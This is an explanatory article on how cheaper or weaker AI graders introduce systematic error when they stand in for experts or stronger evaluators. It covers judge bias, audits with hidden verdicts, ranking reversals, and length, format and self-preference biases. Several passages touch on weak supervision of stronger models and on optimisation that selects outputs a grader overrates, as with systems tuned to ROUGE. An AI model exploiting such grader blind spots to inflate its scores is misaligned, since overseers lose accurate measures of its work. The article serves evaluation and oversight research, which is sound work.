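# Systematic error in weaker AI graders that stand in for stronger evaluators

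## What a weaker grader stands in for

A company has 10,000 answers from a new language model and wants to know what share of them is correct. Its specialists have time to mark 500. So a small, cheap model marks all 10,000, and the company uses the share marked correct as the new model's score. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model). Developers also use model verdicts to filter machine-written training data and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards high-scoring outputs (*Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2026).

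The graded model writes the answers, and the weak grader, a cheaper or less capable model, marks them. The reference evaluator is whoever or whatever would have marked them if money and time had allowed. Here that is the specialists, but elsewhere it is a stronger model or a ground-truth check such as running a program's tests. The weak grader's verdicts are called weak labels, and the reference evaluator's are called strong labels.

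"Weak" describes the grader only relative to the reference evaluator. The grader may also be weaker than the model it grades, especially when that model is a new release. *Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) describes the paradox of trusting a grader on problems beyond its own ability, and proposes giving the grader the solution or problem-specific guidelines, which lets a weaker model rate a stronger one. Solving a problem and grading answers to it are also clearly different skills. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could pass a wrong answer to an elementary maths question that it solved correctly on its own. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, it passed the wrong answer 14 times, but only 3 times when the prompt included a reference solution. These results come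 from a tiny sample and an old model.

### The basic terms, on one set of counts

Suppose the specialists, given unlimited time, would pass 7,000 of the 10,000 answers, for a true score of 0.70. The weak grader's verdicts might be as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Weak grader passes | Weak grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good answers | 6,650 | 350 | 7,000 |
| Truly bad answers | 900 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
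| Total | 7,550 | 2,450 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the grader passes, here 6,650 of 7,000, or 95%. Specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails, here 2,100 of 3,000, or 70%. The agreement rate is the share of all cases where the two verdicts match, here 87.5%. Judge bias is the weak grader's average score for a model minus the reference evaluator's, here 0.755 minus 0.70, or +0.055.

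This grader accepts bad answers far more often than it rejects good ones, so the score it produces is five and a half points too high, even though its agreement rate is 87.5%. That rate is higher than the "over 80%" that Zheng and colleagues cited in support of using GPT-4 as a judge.

### Error that averages out and error that stays

Measurement science has long distinguished systematic error from random error. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the component of error that over repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error varies unpredictably and is usually assumed to average zero. IUPAC, the chemists' standards body, extends the idea of systematic error to results that are categories rather than quantities. In a *systematic examination error*, the wrong category recurs each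 time someone repeats the examination.

A weak grader's systematic error is the part of its error that recurs on the same kind of case. Examples include a preference for answers in a particular position, for longer answers and for the grader's own writing. *CyclicJudge* (2026) cites all three and aims to separate them from noise. Another example is leniency. *Judging the Judges* (2024) modelled each grader as giving the correct verdict some of the time and otherwise marking answers "correct" at a habitual rate. Llama2-70B gave the correct verdict on 66% of cases and marked 99% of the remainder "correct". JudgeLM-7B gave the correct verdict on 68%, but marked only 19% of the remainder "correct". Both models are old, and they are about equally reliable by this measure, but their errors would push a score in opposite directions.

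How much this matters depends on how each kind of error enters the total. Let $B$ be the judge bias, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single weak verdict and $n$ the number of independently drawn cases. The mean squared error of the reported score (its average squared distance from the true score, over many repetitions with fresh cases) is

$$\text{MSE} = B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Only the variance term shrinks as $n$ grows. In the example, $B^2$ is 0.055², or 0.003025, while $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.755 × 0.245 / 10,000, or about 0.0000185. The standard error is the square root of $\sigma^2/n$, about 0.0043, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.747 to 0.763. This narrow interval excludes the true score of 0.70, which lies nearly thirteen standard errors below the estimate.

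The 500 strong labels that the company could afford would have given a more accurate estimate on their own. Their typical error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500), about 0.02, against 0.055 for the 10,000 weak labels. Survey statisticians compare accuracy using effective sample size, which *Missing data as data* describes as the size of the simple random sample that would give an equally accurate estimate. By that measure, the 10,000 weak labels are worth 69 strong ones. A thousand weak labels would have been worth 65, and a million would still be worth 69.

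Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, make the same criticism of public leaderboards. They say that operators respond to unstable rankings by running more comparisons, which narrows the interval around a figure that is still biased. The problem predates AI. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with the official count. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%. The smaller, which followed a sampling design, had 2,700 and an average error of 14%.

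Random mistakes in pass-or-fail verdicts can still shift the average. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 answers are good and a grader flips one verdict in ten at random. It fails about 700 of the good answers and passes about 300 of the 3,000 bad ones, so the measured pass rate is about 0.66 instead of 0.70, and it would be about the same on another 10,000 such answers. This shift of four percentage points counts as systematic because it is predictable, even though the individual mistakes are not. Grading each answer several times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the shift if the flips are independent from call to call, but grading more answers would not.

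### The same mistakes in three uses

When the grader is used to measure a model, wrong passes and wrong fails offset each other. The 350 wrongly failed answers cancel 350 of the 900 wrongly passed ones, so the score is too high by 550 answers. The balance depends on the model being tested, because a worse model gives the grader more wrong answers to pass and fewer right ones to fail. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. It overrates models whose true accuracy is below 0.75 and underrates those above, which narrows the gaps between their scores without changing their order.

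The ranking of models can also be wrong if the grader's sensitivity and specificity differ from one graded model to the next. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves an extreme case for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the grader's answers serve as the answer key and are right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A is right on those 80 and 10 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. Where the grader is wrong, a model matches the key only by also being wrong, so A scores 90 and B, the better model, scores 85. The ranking is exactly reversed among models that, like these, get right everything the grader does and more. Real models don't fit this pattern so neatly, but the order was still badly scrambled, though not reversed, when Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to rank the ten best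 models on that test.

Grading errors do more harm when the grader is used to select outputs, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers don't cancel out. If the company keeps only the answers that the weak grader passed, 900 of the 7,550 it keeps are bad, about 12%, and it also loses 350 good answers. A grader with a judge bias of exactly zero can therefore be a poor filter. The problem is worse when the grader picks a winner from many candidates. Suppose all ten candidate answers to a hard question are wrong and the grader fails each with a probability of 0.70. If its mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes would be 1 − 0.70¹⁰, or about 97%.

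*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could also improve the stronger one through training. But Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) warn in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model trained on weak labels may also learn the grader's errors. They add that these errors are much harder to deal with than uniform label noise, because the errors depend on the case and come from what the weaker model cannot do.

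Optimising against flawed scores predates AI graders. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) describe a summarisation contest whose entrants tuned their systems for ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a text shares with a reference text. The systems' ROUGE scores became indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but human judges found hardly any improvement in the systems' output.

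### The reference evaluator can be wrong too

All of these quantities measure distance from the reference evaluator, which is distance from the truth only if that evaluator is right. Some tasks have a ground truth, such as a proof that a program can verify, but for most open-ended work the reference is a convention. JCGM allows a reference value to be a true value, a measured standard of negligible uncertainty, or a value agreed by convention. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human verdicts are ground truth and that any disagreement among the humans is absent or already resolved.

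The stronger evaluator is often an imperfect reference. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, which was about as often as people agreed with one another. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business judgment marked by human experts, lists among its limitations that another batch of evaluators would produce different numbers. Sometimes the reference is partly a model itself. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories in one test suite, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so agreement figures there mostly describe how well one model matches another.

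A stronger model used as the reference has biases of its own. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict of the small Qwen3-1.7B in 32% of cases and that of the much more capable MiniMax-M2.7 in 14.7%. If the weak grader and the reference evaluator share a bias, comparing them will not reveal it.

Even fixed answer keys contain mistakes. Chaganty and colleagues found an incorrect reference answer, "37 to 41 weeks", to a question about when in pregnancy a mother can feel the fetus move. Two systems gave the same wrong answer and received full ROUGE scores.

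Below, "error" means departure from the reference evaluator's judgment, or from the ground truth where one exists. A user who distrusts the reference evaluator has to fix that problem first, because analyzing the weaker grader won't fix the reference.

### From word overlap to weak supervisors

Before language models could read answers, researchers in translation and summarisation relied for years on cheap formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE to stand in for human judgment. Chaganty and colleagues collected human verdicts on 1,455 distinct answers from question-answering systems and compared them with scores from a version of ROUGE. With a pass mark of 0.5, their counts imply a specificity of about 95% but a sensitivity of only 26%. The formula failed most of the correct answers because the systems had worded them differently from the reference.

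Scoring answers by their overlap with a reference works poorly for chat assistants, since an open-ended question has no single reference answer. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues proposed using strong models as judges instead, and checked them against about 3,000 expert votes and a similar number of crowdsourced ones. They recommended the best model available as the judge. Graders became weak later, as users chose cheaper models or new models overtook the old judges. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines still either treat a judge's output as ground truth or adjust it with rules of thumb, such as combining the verdicts from several prompts.

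Safety researchers deliberately use weak graders to study scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Nobody can test this directly until such systems exist, so Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model and trained a larger one on its labels, an arrangement now known as weak-to-strong supervision. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, likewise substituted weaker models for people as judges of stronger models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because the mistakes of today's small models may not resemble those that people will make when they supervise something more capable than themselves.

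### The order of the work

Anyone who relies on a weak grader first needs an audit sample, a random set of cases that have both a weak and a strong label. The cases where the labels disagree can be used to describe where the systematic error lies, and that description suggests whether more compute or more data might remove it. Testing this should come before any correction, since there is little point in correcting for an error that an easy change would remove.

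Strong labels can then correct the weak grader's scores. The sample efficiency factor measures the gain as how many times as many strong labels one would need to reach the same precision without the weak grader. The remaining uncertainty needs a bound and a rule for sending cases to the reference evaluator.

Training on weak labels raises a further problem, because the stronger model (the student) may inherit the errors of the weaker one (the teacher). Researchers track this with the performance gap recovered (PGR). The gap is the difference in accuracy between the teacher and a student trained on true labels, and PGR is the share of that gap closed by a student trained on the teacher's labels. The next topic is how to reduce the errors the student inherits, and the last is the use of graders as rewards and filters, where optimisation keeps selecting outputs that the grader scores too high.

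## Auditing the weak grader against the reference evaluator

An audit checks the weak grader on a random sample of the outputs that need grading. The reference evaluator marks the sample without knowing what the weak grader decided. Comparing the two sets of labels then shows how often the grader errs and in which direction. The steps are:

1. Fix the grader's model version, prompt and settings.
2. Draw cases at random from the outputs that need grading, with a separate sample for each graded model.
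3. Hide the weak verdicts and have the reference evaluator label every case.
4. For each graded model, estimate the grader's sensitivity $p$ and specificity $q$.
5. Compute the judge bias for each model from $p$, $q$ and the true score $b$, which the strong labels also estimate.

### Drawing the sample

Specialists need to check answers that the weak grader failed as well as those it passed, even though the company will use only the passed ones. In the running example, the grader wrongly passed 900 of the 10,000 answers and wrongly failed 350. Specialists who checked only passed answers would miss the wrong fails and conclude that the score was nine points too high, when it was actually five and a half points too high. A sample of unusually hard questions can also mislead, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity may be quite different on those questions than on the ordinary mix.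 A team can deliberately include more cases of one kind, but only if it knows the rate at which it sampled each kind and weights the results accordingly.

The sample also needs enough bad answers, because specificity is estimated from them alone. A better model gives fewer bad answers, so measuring specificity with the same precision takes more labels. With 500 strong labels on a model whose true score is 0.70, about 350 answers are good and 150 are bad. The standard error is then about 1.2 percentage points for a sensitivity of 95% and 3.7 points for a specificity of 70%. If the model gets 95% of its answers right, only about 25 of the 500 are bad, and the standard error of that specificity rises to about nine points.

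### Hiding the weak verdict

A specialist who knows that the grader passed an answer may look less hard for mistakes in it. The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* tested something close to this. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then revised their estimate after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

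Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Their research helped somewhat, since they moved more strongly towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. But even when the answer was wrong, the research raised their average confidence in it. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation.

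These participants were mostly laypeople facing specialist questions, and they saw the evaluated model's own answer, whereas an auditor might see a grader's verdict on it. The researchers warn that the effect may not carry over to experts. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* describes a comparison group that worked without any AI answers, but it had only ten members, too few to settle how much of the added confidence came from seeing GPT-4's answer first. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about audits. Still, showing the verdict could do a lot of damage, and hiding it takes almost no effort.

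Suppose the specialists see the weak verdicts and defer to them in 40% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. In the running example, recorded agreement rises from 87.5% to 92.5%, measured judge bias falls from 5.5 points to 3.3, and measured specificity rises from 70% to about 81%. These figures improve only because the specialists have copied some of the grader's mistakes into the strong labels, where no later analysis can find them.

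The same precaution applies when the reference evaluator is a stronger model. Its prompt should leave out the weak grader's verdict and reasoning, since researchers have reported confirmation bias in language models too. If human evaluators need help with difficult cases, it seems safer to show them arguments for both verdicts than for one. In an earlier experiment in the same project, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems, and half of them first read its arguments for both options. Those who read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but this finding was exploratory, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

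### Computing the judge bias

Dorner and colleagues write the judge bias as

$$\text{judge bias} = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b.$$

The first term is the share of all answers that are bad but pass, which raises the score. The second is the share that are good but fail, which lowers it. On the audit sample, the result equals the average weak label minus the average strong label. The longer formula separates the two kinds of mistake, which can be large even when they nearly cancel out.

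Suppose the company now wants to compare its model, A, with a competitor, B. A's figures come from the running example, and B's are also invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score $b$ | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity $p$ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Specificity $q$ | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Bad answers that pass, $(1-q)(1-b)$ | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Good answers that fail, $(1-p)b$ | 0.035 | 0.076 |
| Judge bias | +0.055 | −0.028 |
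| Weak grader's score | 0.755 | 0.732 |
| Agreement rate | 87.5% | 87.6% |

B is six points better than A, but the weak grader puts it 2.3 points behind. The agreement rates don't show this, because the grader makes about the same number of mistakes on both models. Most of its mistakes on A are wrong passes, while most on B are wrong fails. This could happen if, say, A's wrong answers were unusually plausible and B's correct answers were oddly worded.

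A judge bias that was the same for both models would not change their order. The order flips here because the two biases differ by 8.3 points, more than the true gap of six. Dorner and colleagues show that, with enough data, the ranking will be correct if the bias on every model is smaller than half the smallest gap between any two true scores. For A and B that limit is three points, and the bias on A exceeds it.

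This is why each graded model needs its own sample. If the company had mixed the two models' answers in equal numbers and audited them together, it would have found an average bias of about +1.4 points. That looks almost harmless, and subtracting it from both scores would still leave A ahead.

With 500 strong labels for each model, each estimate of judge bias has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about +2.4 to +8.6 points for A and from about −5.9 to +0.3 for B. The interval for B just includes zero, so the audit can't establish that the grader is biased on B. It does show that the grader's bias differs between the two models, because the 8.3-point difference is nearly four times its standard error of 2.2 points (if the two samples are independent). With only 100 labels per model, that standard error would be about five points, and the company could easily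 miss the problem.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

Published checks of model graders often report only the rate at which the grader agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues show that readers can infer little about judge bias from this figure. The agreement rate $r$ fixes the total share of mistakes, $1-r$, which includes both wrong passes and wrong fails. Judge bias is the share of wrong passes minus the share of wrong fails, so it can range from $-(1-r)$, if every mistake is a wrong fail, to $1-r$, if every mistake is a wrong pass. The model must give enough good answers for the first extreme to be possible, and enough bad answers for the second.

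An agreement rate of 87.5% on model A is therefore compatible with any measured score from 0.575 to 0.825. Agreement alone guarantees the correct order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$, which is 25 points here. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and a gap of two points would require agreement above 99% on each model.

This is a worst case, and a grader's mistakes will rarely all go the same way. But the worst case for rankings has a fairly natural cause. In the full reversal described earlier, the grader shares every mistake of the better models and passes them all, so its specificity is zero. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the grader gets right, and $x$ the share for a model that gets the same questions right and more. Among the model's correct answers, the grader passes only those that it also got right itself, so its sensitivity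 is $a/x$. The measured score is

$$(1-x) + a,$$

which falls by one point for every point that the model improves. The agreement rate meanwhile stays at $a$ for every model, however good, so it gives no warning that the order has reversed.

A better model doesn't always get right everything a worse one does, but Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research in which the better of two classifiers tended to be right on most of what the worse one got right. They illustrated the result on MMLU with an answer key from GPT-4, which was right on 84% of the questions. They used it to rank Claude Sonnet and a series of fictitious improvements on it, made by correcting some of its wrong answers. GPT-4's key badly distorted the order, as Llama-3 70B's did for ten real models. All of these models date from 2024 or before, so the accuracy figures don't show how accurate current graders are. But the mechanism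 can affect models of any age, as long as the grader shares the mistakes of the models it ranks and misses what the better ones get right.

A further test shows that the pattern of a grader's mistakes can matter more than their number. Dorner and colleagues simulated a grader that gave the correct MMLU answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. It ranked the models almost perfectly, because the random mistakes affected every model in the same way. As a grader, Llama-3 70B made about half as many mistakes but produced a much worse ranking.

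A useless grader can also have high agreement. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, a grader that passes everything agrees with the reference evaluator 95% of the time. Dorner and colleagues suggest balanced agreement, the average of sensitivity and specificity, as a more informative single number. The grader that passes everything would score 50%. But balanced agreement is 82.5% for A and 85% for B, which doesn't reveal the reversal either. An audit report should give sensitivity, specificity and judge bias for each model, along with the number of labels used to calculate them.

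### How much the reference evaluators agree

People often defend a weak grader by pointing out that it agrees with experts almost as often as experts agree with one another. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) reports this comparison for an OpenAI grader. The benchmark tests models on realistic work from 44 occupations, such as legal memos, spreadsheets and engineering designs. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without labels showing which is which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so OpenAI trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons on the 220 tasks it released publicly.

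Each verdict counts as 1 if the evaluator prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on a case is one minus the absolute difference between two verdicts, so a tie and a win have an agreement of 0.5. By this measure, the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

Two evaluators who each tossed a coin to choose between the two pieces of work would agree 50% of the time. The experts are about 21 points above that level and the grader about 16, so the five-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' margin over chance.

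A grader can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If there are no ties, each comparison has a correct verdict, and everyone's mistakes are independent, then experts who agree with each other 70.8% of the time must each be right about 82% of the time, and a perfect grader would agree with them about 82% of the time. The automated grader's 65.7% agreement would mean that it is right about 74% of the time, so the gap in accuracy would be about eight points, compared with five points in agreement. Real experts' mistakes probably aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate why the two agreement rates are hard to compare directly.

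Even equal rates would not make the grader as good as a panel of experts. A second or third expert opinion helps when experts differ because of individual mistakes, but running the same grader again will not remove a mistake it makes every time. For its main results, GDPval had three experts grade each piece of work.

The overall average also hides differences between graded models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the automated grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and they link this to evidence that models favour their own output. If the grader does favour OpenAI's models, an average over all models would understate the problem for the comparisons that interest OpenAI most. For graders and experts alike, agreement was highest on the least capable models. Their work was easy to tell apart from a professional's and usually lost, so the high agreement partly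 reflects how easy the comparison was.

The agreement rate also leaves out work that the grader couldn't handle. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that needed internet access and three that needed programming languages the grader couldn't run. They also excluded cases where the grader hit a system error or returned no valid score. These exclusions are reasonable as long as the grader's users exclude the same cases from its scores. Blinding was also imperfect, because experts may have recognised some models by their style and Grok's responses occasionally included its name. OpenAI does not consider the automated grader a full substitute for experts.

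An auditor should collect at least two independent strong labels on part of the sample, because noise in the strong labels can make the grader look worse or better than it is. Suppose that the weak grader is flawless, that 70% of the answers are good, and that each specialist marks one answer in ten wrongly at random. The specialists' mistakes alone would then produce a measured sensitivity of about 95%, a specificity of about 79% and a judge bias of +4 points. If the specialists disagree as often as this error rate implies, the auditor should settle disputed cases by majority or discussion before estimating anything about the grader.

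### When to repeat the audit

An audit covers one grader on one model's answers to one kind of question. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurate fine-tuned graders, which are models given extra training on example verdicts, remain when the models they grade and the questions change.

Singh and colleagues took questions with known correct answers from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Nine models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, four weaker and mostly older models were right on 17% to 26% of attempts, and five stronger ones on 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues then paired a right answer with a wrong answer from the same model, so that the grader could not use differences in style between models to identify the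 right one. The grader had to pick the right answer, and its score took into account whether the order of the two answers affected its choice.

Singh and colleagues trained three base models of 8 to 24 billion parameters as graders, each with three methods. One method had the grader imitate correct verdicts, another had it learn from correct and incorrect verdicts side by side, and the third combined the two. All nine graders trained on the weaker models' answers did worse when judging the stronger models' answers. On DeepScaleR the drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, with no consistent pattern by base model or training method. They therefore recommend checking each grader individually.

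Part of this loss may arise because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. To find out how much outdated training contributed, Singh and colleagues trained the same base models on the stronger models' answers. The new graders were better at judging those answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The Llama-3.1-8B grader trained by imitation had lost 4.1 points, and training on the new answers recovered only 0.3, so the loss seems to have come mainly from the difficulty of the answers. The new graders also performed fairly well on the older answers, scoring at most 3.3 points below the graders trained on those answers and sometimes above them.

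Singh and colleagues also found that graders were less accurate on questions they had never seen than on new answers to questions from their training data. The gap appeared in 17 of 18 comparisons on DeepScaleR and was as large as 10.2 points. An audit that reuses questions from the grader's training will therefore overstate its accuracy on new questions.

The exact sizes of these losses probably don't transfer to other settings. The experiments covered fairly small graders that chose between two answers, and they did not measure sensitivity, specificity or judge bias. Singh and colleagues also had to drop every question that a model got right on all 20 attempts or wrong on all 20. That left only the questions each model answered inconsistently, about 36% to 65% of the DeepScaleR questions depending on the model. General-purpose models that are only prompted to grade may age differently.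 Still, the direction of the result was the same for every grader, and the direction is what matters for audits. Accuracy measured on last year's models is likely to be too optimistic for this year's.

A new graded model or a new kind of question therefore requires a new sample of strong labels, especially if the model is stronger than those in the last audit. A first check can be smaller than the original audit. With 200 labels, the standard error of the judge bias in the running example is about 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect a bias well above five points but too large to rank two models that are a point or two apart.

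A change to the grader takes less work to check. If the company rewrites the grader's prompt or its supplier updates the underlying model, the strong labels from the last audit are still valid for the old answers. The company can run the new grader on the same cases and recompute its sensitivity and specificity without new labels from the specialists. However, it should not keep adjusting the prompt to do well on those cases, because the sample would then no longer show how the grader performs on answers not used for tuning.

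## Describing where the systematic error lies

The audit gives one judge bias for each graded model. To fix the error, or to predict how it will affect the next model, the company also needs to know which answers it comes from. It can start by splitting the audited answers by a visible feature such as length. Suppose 4,000 of model A's 10,000 answers are long and 6,000 are short (these figures are invented, like the earlier ones). Among the long answers, the weak grader passes 700 of the 1,400 bad ones and fails 70 of the 2,600 good ones, a judge bias of +15.8 points. Among the short answers, it passes 200 of the 1,600 bad ones and fails 280 of the 4,400 good ones, a bias of −1.3 points. The whole bias of +5.5 points therefore comes from the long answers. An audit sample of 500 is enough to show this, because the 17-point gap between the two groups is about five times its standard error.

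The grader may be rewarding length, or the long answers might mostly belong to hard questions, where the grader can't spot mistakes. An instruction to ignore length would help only in the first case.

### Three sources of error

Some errors occur because the grader gives weight to features unrelated to quality that the reference evaluator would ignore, such as an answer's position, its length or its resemblance to the grader's own style. Changing one of these features alone can change the verdict.

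Other errors occur when the grader lacks the ability to tell whether a hard answer is right. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that graders without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. But a grader that lacks information can also appear to lack ability. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) asked graders of different capability whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims. Without the document, their balanced accuracy (the balanced agreement described earlier) was between 0.565 and 0.587, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The more capable graders didn't close the gap, although the range of graders was narrow.

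A grader can also identify a mistake and still pass the answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model graders with experts on students' maths solutions, describes two cases where the grader identified the student's key error but still gave too high a score. The grader's standard was too lenient in those cases, so a stricter marking scheme might help. A quick way to look for this problem is to read the grader's explanations for a few dozen answers it wrongly passed.

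The third source is errors the grader shares with the graded model. The grader passes a wrong answer because it would have given the same answer itself. To find these errors, the company can have the grader answer each question before seeing the graded model's answer, then check whether its wrong passes cluster where the two answers match.

### Controlled edits

A controlled edit changes one feature of an answer and leaves its quality alone. Any consistent change in the verdict is then a preference unrelated to quality. The difficulty is that a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its grammar or improve its structure. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice, so that both versions carry the side effects of rewriting. The procedure is:

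1. Have a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature.
2. Have it rewrite the result to take the feature out again.
3. Ask people which of the two rewritten versions they prefer.
4. Show both versions to the grader, in both orders, and record how often it prefers the one with the feature.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses this design with 100 human-judged pairs for each feature. It reports how often the grader prefers the edited version and how often that preference differs from the human majority's. The second figure matters because people may also like the feature, in which case the grader's preference is not an error.

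Sadman Kabir Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), a different work from the 2024 paper of the same title, tests five graders from 2025 or earlier on controlled pairs: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the version with the feature minus the share against it, so it runs from −1 to +1. Formatting had the largest effect. Given the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullets and bold, four graders favoured markdown, scoring from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for those four graders. The human figure is rough because the annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs.

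Length bias differed by model family. On 50 pairs where the longer version mostly added filler, Llama scored +0.44, Gemini Pro +0.40, Gemini Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude −0.12. With so few pairs, Claude's score is consistent with no preference, but the gap between Llama and Claude is about three standard errors, enough to rule out using the same length correction for every grader. Bias also depended on the subject. Claude's preference for markdown was +1.00 on maths questions and zero on creative writing, so a test on creative writing alone would not have detected it.

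It is sometimes hard to tell whether an edit that changes a grader's score has exposed a bias. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, made seven kinds of edit to answers to 4,500 questions and had seven graders score the results from 1 to 10. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding a note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points on average. Xu and colleagues count this as bias because the answer itself had not changed. Yet other people's opinions are ordinarily some evidence of quality, and a grader might reasonably use them when its own verdict is uncertain. A note that 92% had found the answer helpful also lowered the score, by nearly half a point, which is harder to defend.

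Controlled edits need no strong labels, so a team can run thousands of them cheaply. But they don't measure how much a preference adds to a real model's judge bias, which also depends on how often that model's answers have the preferred feature. For example, a strong preference for markdown does little harm to a ranking if all the models format their answers alike.

### Regression on features of the case

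Regression starts from the audit sample instead of from edited answers. Let $w_i$ and $s_i$ be the weak and strong labels for case $i$, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{ik}$ be features of the case, such as length, topic or difficulty. The simplest version is

$$w_i - s_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_k x_{ik} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Each coefficient $\beta$ estimates how much the judge bias changes with one feature when the others stay the same, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what remains unexplained. Fitting the model separately to good and bad answers is often worthwhile, since the features that lead to wrong passes may differ from those that lead to wrong fails.

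The running example shows why the other features matter. Suppose the company has the weak grader answer every question, and sorts A's 3,000 bad answers by length and by whether the grader's own answer contains the same mistake.

| Bad answers that pass | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Grader makes the same mistake | 600 of 800 (75%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Grader does not | 100 of 600 (17%) | 50 of 1,400 (4%) |
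| All bad answers | 700 of 1,400 (50%) | 200 of 1,600 (12.5%) |

Overall, bad answers pass four times as often when they are long, but length makes no difference where the grader shares the mistake. Most of the apparent length bias arises because long answers contain more shared mistakes. If the company removed the real length preference, so that the 600 long answers in the second row passed at the same rate as the short ones, the judge bias would fall only from +5.5 to +4.7 points. A reader who saw only the bottom row would have expected it to fall almost to zero.

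An audit sample of 500 has about 150 bad answers, and only ten would be short and contain a shared mistake. The company should therefore choose a few features in advance. *Skewed Score* (2025) offers a Bayesian version of this regression that handles small groups better, because it estimates the effects of individual graders and questions jointly and pulls poorly measured effects towards the average. The paper's demonstrations use simulated data.

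Research on self-preference faces the same confounding problem. A grader that scores its own answers higher than other models' answers may be biased, or it may simply write better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted judgment of each answer from the grader's score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap, but nearly every other grader also rated its work among the best. Once the paper's regression controlled for quality and for differences between graders, no significant self-preference remained among the ten models.

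*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reaches a different result on medical questions. Each of its graders ranked its own answers higher than a panel of outside graders did, and favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names is a weak safeguard. But the panel's rankings are not ground truth, and the tasks differ too much for either result to settle the question in general.

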